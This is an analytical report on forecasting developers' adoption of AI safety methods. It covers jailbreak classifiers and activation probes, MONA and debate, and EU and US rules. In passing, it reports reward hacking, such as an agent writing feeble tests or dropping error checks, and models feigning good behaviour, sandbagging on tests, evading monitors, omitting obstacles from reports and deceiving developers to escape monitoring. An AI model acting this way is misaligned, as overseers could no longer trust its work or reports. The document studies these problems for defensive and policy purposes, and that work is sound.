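- Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result. Its cost comes mainly from the human work, since a person must divide up every task.

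They suggest that well-funded public projects, which face less competitive pressure, may be better placed to pursue these methods. The pair based the ratings on their own judgement and describe the analysis as exploratory.

Their comparison also gives a reason not to fund only methods that developers will adopt. The cheap methods that learn from feedback share a training process, so they tend to fail in the same conditions, for instance when a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. A company might have ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, no better than a single safeguard. An expensive method that fails in different conditions may therefore do more good once in use (a higher *B* in the grant formula), which can outweigh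 its lower chance of adoption.

### Anthropic's classifiers before and after a redesign

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The company writes rules describing permitted and forbidden content, mainly about weapons. A language model generates training examples from these rules, and smaller models called classifiers learn from the examples to recognise forbidden content. In the 2025 version, one classifier screened the user's input, and another checked the answer as it appeared and could stop it partway. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

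Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its protection added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to only about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic puts its extra computing at roughly 1% of the model's. The paper's figure is 3.5%, but that is relative to the older safeguard's extra computing, which was 23.7% of the model's. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, the two figures are roughly consistent.

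The table shows what the change is worth at an assumed level of spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives $4.76 billion a year. For simplicity, the example assumes that this sum contains no spending on classifiers and that the classifiers screen all traffic.

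| | 2025 version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Yearly cost on $4.76 billion | About $1.13 billion | About $48 million |
| Refusals per million requests | 3,800 more than without it | 500 |

The drop in refusals looks smaller in a like-for-like comparison. When Cunningham and colleagues measured an older-style system alongside the new one, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the successor's 0.05% is a cut of about a third. The new system refuses slightly more than two intermediate designs did (0.038% and 0.036%), but it needs far less compute. A forecaster who looks at only one part of the tax, such as refusals or compute, would miss this trade-off.

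The computing bill may also understate the cost. According to Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, customer demand exceeds the available computing power. If the company's capacity for serving customers were fixed, a 23.7% overhead would let it answer only 1/1.237, or 81%, of the requests it otherwise could. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. If revenue fell in proportion to requests, the loss at that rate would be about $6.2 billion a year, compared with roughly $0.3 billion for a 1% overhead.

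The company could instead take the computing from research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research, so any increase for safety must come from the other two. On his baseline assumptions, capability research becomes the better place to take computing from once it uses more than 64% of the total, however much its release would later benefit customers. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, though that share includes free users and some safety work. Gan asks what a regulator should prefer, and a company may choose differently. His division still helps with forecasting, because a classifier uses computing that could serve customers, whereas a new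 training method uses computing that could go to the company's own research.

### Why activation probes cost so little

Anthropic reduced the computing its safeguard needs in two steps. It first used a small classifier to screen traffic for a larger one, along with newer models and more efficient software, which cut the computing to about 28% of the older-style system's. It then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which cut the computing to 3.5%. When a model writes, it computes a long list of internal signals for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each signal by a learned weight and turns the sum into a score for harmful content. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already computed the signals.

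Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They count 46 layers with 4,096 signals each, so a probe needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096, or 377,000, operations per token. Passing the same token through a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. The team also averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training to keep it from reacting to single odd words.

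The probe screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The cost of such an arrangement is:

cost per conversation = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ is the cost of the larger classifier and *f* is the fraction of conversations sent on to it. An earlier design used a small classifier for the first check, at about a third of the larger one's cost, and sent on about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, that design cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With a probe, *c*₁ is close to zero and *f* was about 5.5%, so the cost is 0.055, about an eighth as much, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

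Anthropic ran the new system for a month from 1 December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper calls this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. The paper also states that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would place it at the third level of adoption. Confirmation in a system card would strengthen this case.

Google's Gemini is a second place to look for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how researchers turned them from a diagnostic tool into a safety monitor. It cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. A forecaster scoring Gemini at the third level should look for a statement from Google that names the model version and says that probes run on its live traffic.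 The low cost of probes makes such a statement more likely, but is not enough for that score.

### MONA and debate

MONA and debate change how a developer trains the model, so their costs are harder to measure than those of probes and classifiers, which leave the model unchanged.

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It aims to prevent a model from learning a long plan that earns a high reward in a way nobody wanted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that takes several steps learns to choose each one for its effect on the total reward:

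ordinary reward for step *t* = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA drops the later terms and adds an approval score *a*ₜ, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the step to be:

MONA reward for step *t* = *r*ₜ + *a*ₜ

Suppose that a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. With careful tests its program passes 60% of the time, and with feeble tests it passes 95% of the time. Ordinary training rewards the agent for feeble tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, an overseer reads the tests when the agent writes them and gives the careful ones 0.8 and the feeble ones 0.3. Later success earns the test-writing step nothing, so the agent learns to write careful tests. (The figures are invented.)

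The method may make an agent less capable than one that learns from results, because the overseer's foresight is limited. If an unusual first step would lead to an excellent program but the overseer doesn't see why, the agent gets a low score for it and stops trying it.

Debate has a more visible cost. It trains models by rewarding the winner of each debate, and relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Dung and Mai note that it is expensive compared with established methods, because the models argue over several rounds and a person judges the winner. They suggest it could be made cheaper by replacing the human judge with a model, or by using only a small amount of debate training if that proves to be enough.

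The choice of judge affects cost most in large training runs. If a person takes ten minutes to judge each debate and earns $30 an hour, each verdict costs $5. A training run with 100,000 debates would cost $500,000 in judging, which a frontier developer could easily afford. With 10 million debates, judging would cost $50 million and take 1.7 million hours of work. A model that judges well enough removes most of this cost, but the developer then has to trust its verdicts.

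### The exchange between Shah and Roger

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's call for proposals led Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on MONA, and Fabien Roger of Anthropic to argue publicly about whether outsiders should work on methods like these. Shah welcomed the call but thought it gave too little weight to building systems that do what their developers intend. He wanted more work on training with debate, on MONA and on designs that combine several safety methods. He granted that this research suits companies better, since it needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing. But he thought universities and non-profits should try anyway because they are so much larger than the frontier developers.

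Roger replied with a dilemma. If a method of this kind makes models more capable, developers will use it with or without a push from safety researchers, because the techniques are easy to find. If it doesn't, they will leave it alone, because the evidence that it reduces risk is too weak to justify the cost. In both cases the outside research changes little. He held this view with low confidence and listed what would change his mind:

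- Progress on methods with no tax that are too hard for product teams to develop by default, but that those teams would use once someone had made them work. He thought robust unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, might qualify.
- Demonstrations that leaving out a precaution leads to very bad outcomes in realistic conditions.
- Evidence that a method speeds up work in areas that matter for safety, such as alignment research itself.

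Shah said that MONA is easy to describe but hard to use well. His team had found it about as easy to run as ordinary reinforcement learning, and he thought a developer could use it in production almost at once. He saw no reason to do so yet, because it carries an alignment tax and RLHF and its relatives still worked well enough. The hard part is giving good approval scores. A company that first tried MONA on the day it needed it would score badly, get a poor model and learn little about what MONA could do, while a team that had practised for years would get a better result. He admitted that debate did not work yet, but thought it more likely than not to produce decent results on at least one language-model task, possibly a toy one, by the end of 2025. He also doubted that capability teams would make debate succeed by themselves, because it involves many small design decisions and expensive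 training with several models.

Roger thought that a team with a visible long-term problem would obviously shorten the model's horizon. Shah replied that the team might not recognise the problem. He imagined a coding model that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When errors appear after release, engineers attribute them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. A model trained with MONA keeps the checks, and the company notices only that the code has fewer bugs. In this example MONA measurably improves the product, but nobody at the company would have known to look for it.

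Roger conceded that the scenario was at least plausible and added a note to his original comment saying he had been at least somewhat wrong. He expected the scenario to become much more likely once developers saw long-term failures in their products. But he still expected hidden long-term reward hacking to be unlikely in the AI systems that will do most to speed up safety research, and he advised developers to prioritize other precautions, such as control or using weaker models where possible.

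The two also differed over disclosure. Roger suggested that developers reveal enough about their training for outsiders to notice when a failure probably came from long-term optimisation. Shah thought this would require a drastic increase in openness, which would conflict with security and commercial secrecy.

The events of 2026 did not settle the dispute. The Hugging Face attack resembles the long-term failure that Shah and Roger discussed, but it happened during testing, and OpenAI responded mainly with isolation and monitoring, the kind of precaution Roger had prioritized.

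Anthropic's classifiers are evidence against one half of Roger's dilemma. They don't make Claude more capable, and the first version would have needed nearly a quarter more computing, yet the company kept working on them. Sharma and colleagues explain that the work was part of Anthropic's commitments under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer may use a method that has no product benefit if it has already promised to prevent the harm the method addresses. Such promises are much vaguer for the dangers that MONA and debate address.

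### Debate, critics and verifiers in 2026

Two simpler methods share debate's idea that one AI system can help check another. In one, a critic model points out flaws in an answer but has no opponent. In the other, a verifier model grades the answer against a rubric. Each takes fewer resources than debate but loses some of the protection that an opponent was meant to provide.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Who decides | Public evidence of use in training |
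|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two models argue over several rounds | A person, or a model in the person's place | Dung and Mai knew of no use in a leading model in late 2025 |
| Critic model | One model writes objections | A person or a model | The extent of use is not public |
| Verifier model | One model grades each criterion | The model, with software that combines the grades | Developers' technical reports point to rubrics and programmed checks |

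The companies' own statements are the firmest evidence, and they mainly describe use of the simplest form. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is one example, and the technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi mentioned earlier point to rubrics. The companies have disclosed much less about the more elaborate forms, and the International AI Safety Report finds that the extent to which they use critics and debate is unknown.

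Press reports deserve less weight, even from good newspapers, because secondhand accounts can get the status of a decision wrong. For example, OpenAI was reported to have scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company later described the model as held back. A press report that a company trains its models with a secret verifier should raise a forecaster's estimate, but it should not resolve a question that requires a system card.

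Dung and Mai's statement doesn't show whether Shah's forecast about debate was right either, because they looked for debate in a highly capable general system, while Shah would have accepted a decent result on a toy task.

### From the tax to a forecast

A method's current alignment tax is a poor guide to adoption if further work can reduce it. Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers more than twentyfold in about a year, partly by using linear probes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had described these as a diagnostic tool in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic's staff turned them into a safeguard for live traffic. A forecaster should therefore ask what the tax would be after a year of serious effort, and who is likely to make that effort.

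The disagreement between Shah and Roger then becomes a disagreement about one number. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that developers will see costly long-term failures in their products by 2029. If they do, and a funder has paid for years of design work on MONA, they adopt it with a probability of 50%. If they see no such failures, the probability is 2% with or without the grant. The chance of adoption with the grant is:

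*p*₁ = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 16.4%

On Shah's view, developers who start late do badly. If their chance of adopting MONA after a failure is 20% without the earlier work, then *p*₀ is 7.4% and the grant adds 9 percentage points. On Roger's original view, they would find what they need anyway. If their chance without the earlier work is 45%, then *p*₀ is 14.9% and the grant adds 1.5 points. The forecast of adoption with a grant is the same on both views, but the grant raises the chance of adoption by six times as much if Shah is right.

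An experiment could narrow this gap. Two teams could train models on the same realistic coding task, one that has practised giving approval scores and one that has only read a description of MONA. If the second team's model is nearly as good, the method is easy to find and Roger's figure is closer to the truth. If it is much worse, the earlier design work has value that a product team could not quickly replace.

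## Signal three: will a law or an auditor ask for it?

Anthropic kept paying for its classifiers partly because it had promised that kind of protection in its safety framework. Until recently, a company could drop such a promise without breaking any law aimed at AI developers. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027. In the EU, developers of the most capable models have had binding duties since August 2025. A law can therefore lead a developer to adopt a method that no customer would ask for. But most of these laws require a result, such as a risk assessment, and let the developer choose the method.

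### How a legal duty reaches a research method

Suppose a law requires developers to assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Legislators rarely know which test is best, so they leave the detail to a standard or code, which might recommend trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. A regulator or auditor then checks whether the developer ran such a trial, and the developer faces a penalty if it didn't. This gives developers a reason to use research that improves these trials.

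Each step can fail. The law may not cover the company, or may take effect too late for the forecast. The code may list several methods, in which case the developer will probably pick the cheapest. The auditor may read only the developer's own documents. The penalty may be smaller than the cost of the method.

The European think tank interface explains that drafters also face a trade-off, because very specific rules become obsolete before anyone applies them, while vague rules leave companies unsure what counts as compliance. The AI Act uses broad wording and leaves the detail to a code of practice.

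### The EU code and the "state of the art"

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that the AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules have covered new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

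Signing the code is voluntary. CSET expects regulators to presume that companies following the code comply with the Act, although the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 but Meta refused, so the code is weaker evidence about what Meta will do.

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms that determine how much the code requires of developers. "Best practice" means the methods that providers themselves accept as best. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure suits its purpose and may be based on either.

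The code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, but it requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate". A better evaluation could therefore become expected before any developer uses it, while a better training method has to compete with the methods providers already accept. This difference is one of degree, because according to the code's introduction, appropriate measures will often need to be state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

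The table shows how the chapter treats several kinds of research.

| Research output | Treatment in the code |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities and tendencies | Required, at state-of-the-art level |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, with exceptions |
| Sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out | Listed security measure; a developer that omits it must meet the same goal another way |
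| Red-teaming and model organisms | Examples of evaluation methods |
| Filtering of training data, monitoring of outputs, training to refuse | Examples of mitigations |
| Transparency of a model's reasoning; defences against a model that subverts its safeguards | Examples of emerging mitigations |
| Mechanistic interpretability, debate, MONA | Not named |

The control agenda does well on this signal because sandboxes are among the few alignment-related methods for which the code requires either the method or an equivalent. Interpretability has only indirect support. The code lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of risk, and it provides for evaluators to see a model's internal signals where appropriate. Delaney and colleagues suggested in 2024 that rules requiring explainable decisions might push companies towards research on how models work. The code could have that effect,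 but a developer can comply with its text without doing any interpretability research.

The code supports evaluation research much more specifically. It treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations and requires developers to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test. Outside evaluators must not depend financially on the developer. A developer may go without them if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed the process, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. Research groups that train more evaluators would make the second exception harder to use.

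Wording that encourages a method without requiring it still gives outside researchers a way to influence developers. Signatories that rely on a best practice or state-of-the-art method to show compliance must record why they chose it and show the record to the EU's AI Office on request. If a university team demonstrates that a different safeguard works better on current models, the Office can ask each signatory why it doesn't use that safeguard. Funding such a demonstration could make adoption more likely even if no developer had shown interest.

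Under the code, a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently also counts as an advance in the state of the art, which favours methods with a low alignment tax.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names no alignment method at all. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they:

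- set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test for them
- apply mitigations and review whether they are adequate before release
- use third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- protect unreleased models from theft
- manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

These topics create demand most clearly for evaluations, and the topic of internal use creates some demand for control. The law doesn't require evidence that a model has the goals its developer intended. A developer could in principle describe its approach to every topic without using interpretability, debate or any new training method.

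Developers must publish the summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and they can include it in a system card. This gives forecasters better evidence of whether they use a method in testing. However, developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, so the summary may not identify the method.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it will require large developers to publish and follow risk frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) goes further: no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial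 Services will have the power to make rules. A future rule could require a particular kind of test, so demand for research may change without another vote by legislators.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these with the self-reporting on which the earlier laws mainly rely. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the framework requirement also starts then.

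| Rule | Applies from | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | AI Office, with outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | New state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
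| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Independent auditor; Attorney General enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The New York amounts come from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, which listed them before the final version became law. The Illinois amounts come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

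The Illinois auditor checks a company's compliance, not whether its models are safe. If a framework promises to run an activation probe on all customer traffic, the auditor can look for records that the probe ran, but a promise of "appropriate monitoring" leaves little to test. The audit should therefore help most to keep a method in use after a developer has specifically promised it.

The American fines alone are too small to explain adoption. At Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, a $1 million fine equals about 16 minutes of sales. Even the cheap version of its classifiers would cost about $48 million a year on the earlier estimate, so a company that considered only a single fine would switch them off. The maximum EU fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be nearly $1 billion if Anthropic's revenue in the second half of the year matched the first. Reputation and the risk of lawsuits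 add to the pressure everywhere, but they are harder to include in a forecast.

Laws also tend to follow what developers already do. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, though their reporting was inconsistent. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the EU code with what leading companies had voluntarily adopted. A forecaster can make the same comparison for a single method. If most developers already use it, a new law mainly makes them less likely to drop it. If few do, the law could lead more developers to adopt it, as long as its wording covers the method.

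### Watermarking: a method that waited for a law

Text watermarking can help test whether legal demand drives adoption. OpenAI built a text watermark but chose not to release it, while Google released one before the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content began to apply.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally picks one at random. In a 2022 talk, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described a way to hide a signal in that choice. A secret key and the preceding words generate a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. If *p* is the probability of the candidate, the model picks the word with the highest value of:

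*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose "big" has a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the key gives them *r* values of 0.5 and 0.7. The resulting scores are 0.32 and 0.41, so the model writes "large". Over many sentences it still writes "big" 60% of the time, so readers notice no change in style. Anyone with the key can recompute *r* for each word in a text and average ln(1/(1 − *r*)). Ordinary text averages about 1, while watermarked text averages more because the model favoured words with a high *r*. The signal is weak when only one word is plausible and gets clearer in longer texts.

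The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working watermark but had held it back after a long internal debate. The article cited a survey in which some ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it marked their text and a rival did not. OpenAI then confirmed that it had developed the method. It said that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model rewrite it, and that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

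Google DeepMind added its own text watermark, SynthID, to Gemini in 2024 and later published the code. Both companies could build a watermark, but OpenAI had more to lose from using one. Many people wrote with its main product, a chatbot, and any user who disliked the mark could switch to a rival chatbot. A law that requires rivals to mark their text as well removes part of that disadvantage.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since revised parts of the timetable, so a forecaster should check the amended text. A budget bill published by the New York State Senate contains a similar requirement for provenance data, which records where content came from.

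A watermark is only one way to meet the EU's requirement for a mark that software can detect. The Act's introduction also mentions metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. OpenAI had already attached metadata to its images in 2024, which is cheaper than a watermark and doesn't alter the image. But metadata disappears when someone copies text from a chatbot into an email, so a company that wants to mark plain text has fewer alternatives, unless it can persuade regulators that a log of past outputs is enough or that a robust text mark is not yet feasible.

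OpenAI will very likely mark some of its output for European users once the duty applies to it, but it is much less certain that ChatGPT's text will carry the kind of watermark that OpenAI built. A forecast should therefore treat these as separate claims. Forecasters can resolve the second claim only if OpenAI documents the method or releases a detector that outsiders can test.

The case also shows how customer demand and legal demand can conflict. A forecaster in 2024 who looked only at the product signal would have correctly expected OpenAI to hold the watermark back. The legal signal was already visible because the AI Act had become law that summer, but its requirement to mark AI-generated content would not apply for two more years.

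### Do developers avoid research that could create liability?

Legal demand may also discourage research. If a developer's own staff show that its model deceives users, a lawyer could later cite the study to prove the company knew of the danger, and a legislator could cite it to argue for stricter rules. A cautious company might prefer not to run the study, or to run it without writing much down.

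California's law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework but sets few minimum requirements for what the framework must contain, so developers have a reason to commit to less. A company that commits to monitor every internal use of its models takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "regularly review monitoring". Lawyers will probably advise the vaguer wording, even if the engineers do the same work either way.

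There is some evidence of this problem in other industries. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) studies whether insurers could act as private regulators of frontier developers, for example by auditing them or insuring only those that follow certain practices. He cites critics who found cases of insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by checking boxes or hiding information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, still thinks insurance could reduce catastrophic risks from AI if governments designed a narrow mandate for it. He finds that whether insurers reduce harm depends on the client, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and the structure of the insurance market.

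The new rules include several protections that weaken a company's incentive to avoid looking for problems. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Its law counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident, but not if the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so researchers can run such tests without creating an incident that the company must report on that ground.

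Developers' behaviour also counts against a strong version of the argument. OpenAI published its own findings that newer models were better at evading some monitors and more likely to omit known obstacles from reports. If avoiding liability were the company's main concern, it would have been easier to leave those results out. Still, outsiders see only the studies a company publishes, so they can't tell whether a developer decided not to run a test or nobody thought of it.

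Better evidence should appear soon. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. Many complaints about abandoned or suppressed tests would support the avoidance argument, but a lack of complaints would be weaker evidence against it, since the staff who know about a cancelled study may be few and easy to identify.

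The evidence so far suggests that liability affects what developers promise and disclose more than what they study, so a forecaster should apply most of the discount for legal risk to the chance of disclosure. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of using a method that could reveal serious faults in its product, and normally a 60% chance of disclosing that use. If legal risk cuts the chance of disclosure to 40%, the forecast for a question that depends on a system card falls from 30% to 20%, although the chance of use is unchanged.

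### A checklist for legal demand

Four checks show how much weight a law deserves in a forecast:

- **Is the duty binding?** A statute counts for more than a voluntary code. A code that helps a company to comply with a statute falls between them.
- **Is the method named?** A required method is the strongest case. An example in a list makes a method easier to justify, while "state of the art" helps only if experts agree that the method belongs there.
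- **Who checks?** An outside auditor with access to records creates more pressure than a report that the developer writes about itself. It also matters whether the auditor can question the adequacy of the framework.
- **When does it apply?** The duty must start early enough for the developer to act and for evidence to appear before the forecast closes. Dates can move.

A rough calculation shows how the answers combine. Let *q* be the chance that a developer uses the method without any legal pressure, *d* the chance that the duty binds it in time, *m* the chance that it would choose this method to comply, and *c* the chance that checks and penalties are strong enough to make it do so. Then:

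chance of use = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *m* × *c*

Suppose a method has *q* = 20%, *d* = 90% and *c* = 60%. If the law requires only appropriate safeguards and *m* is 30%, the chance of use rises to 33%. If a code names the method and *m* is 80%, it rises to 55%. If legislators then postpone the duty and *d* falls to 20%, the chance for the named method drops to 28%, which is lower than the 33% for the unnamed method without the delay. These inputs are invented, and in practice they affect one another. For example, a strict regulator may also make a developer more likely to choose the method that the code names.

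## Signal four: does the work attract staff and reputation?

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, scores poorly on product reliability, cost and legal demand. It rarely fixes faults that customers notice, it takes years of skilled work, and neither the EU code nor California's law mentions it. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ people to do it.

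Delaney and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies may pursue interpretability because it helps them hire, since people with technical skills can recognise impressive work even though most customers will not notice progress. Their report also says that the enthusiasm might come from one company's values and history rather than from an incentive that all developers share, because Anthropic had produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers it discusses (its corrected table lists 19).

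### Do researchers choose employers for their safety record?

People who can train frontier models are scarce, so they have leverage over their employers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that an OpenAI investor thinks AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. OpenAI staff told her they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI says its positions follow from what it sees in its technology. On 1 October, the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi treats as a sign that its tolerance of dissent has limits.

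Meta's offers to researchers at rival companies in the summer of 2025, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars, were close to an experiment on the value of a good reputation. OpenAI responded with bonuses. According to Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic left its pay structure alone and lost two people to Meta, while OpenAI lost "several dozen". Amodei was speaking at an investment bank's conference, where he had an incentive to present his company well, and OpenAI had more staff to lose. But even if OpenAI were five times as large as Anthropic, it would have lost only ten people at Anthropic's rate.

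Broader counts of staff movements show the same pattern, though less clearly. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) tracks careers using a database of 650 million professionals. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from Zeki Data, a British company that follows 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies.

| Company | Hires of 2021 to early 2023 still there two years later (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
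|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

A fast-growing company has many hires for each departure whatever its staff think of it. If headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year and the company makes *r* hires for each departure, the share of staff who leave is:

share who leave = *g* / (*r* − 1)

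Zeki puts yearly growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. The formula then gives a yearly loss of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These figures are rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods, but they are similar to the yearly losses of about 11% and 18% implied by SignalFire's retention data. Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI therefore seems real, but smaller than the ratios of 22 and 5.7 suggest. DeepMind kept its hires almost as well as Anthropic did in SignalFire's data, so retention alone does not identify the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

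SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Its researchers warned that some of this was to be expected of a "hot new startup", according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Three months later, SignalFire judged Meta the best of the large technology companies at hiring and keeping engineers, but left out the younger companies because they were too small and too new to assess, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

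Counts of moves do not show why people moved, but some have explained their reasons. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in March 2026 and praised its "talent, research taste and values". Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI's robotics division over its contract with the Pentagon. Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, shortly after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team he had helped lead. Anthropic has lost people for similar reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and was first author of the 2025 classifier paper, resigned in February 2026, partly because the company had changed a long-held safety policy. In his farewell letter, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our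 actions".

Most of these people were reacting to a contract, a closed team or a changed promise. This is good evidence that a developer's conduct affects recruitment, but weaker evidence that a particular research programme does. A survey asking recent hires which other offers they had, and whether a named team changed their decision, would be much more useful than counts of departures.

The best evidence that research itself attracts staff comes from DeepMind's limits on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive ones. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened one of the company's main attractions. DeepMind's hires for each departure fell from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 in 2026. Current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned pay, morale and shares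 in companies about to go public, so the new rules can explain only part of the fall.

DeepMind's decision also limits how far a forecaster should trust this signal. The company was competing hard for researchers, yet it restricted publication, which they value, to keep its methods from competitors. Interpretability mostly avoids this conflict because publishing it reveals little that competitors could use, so developers can offer researchers a public career in it without giving up much of their advantage.

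### How interpretability became a programme

Chris Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders made it central to the new company and applied it to language models. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the work had no commercial value for about its first four years, but that Anthropic kept the team and published all its results because understanding these models is a public good.

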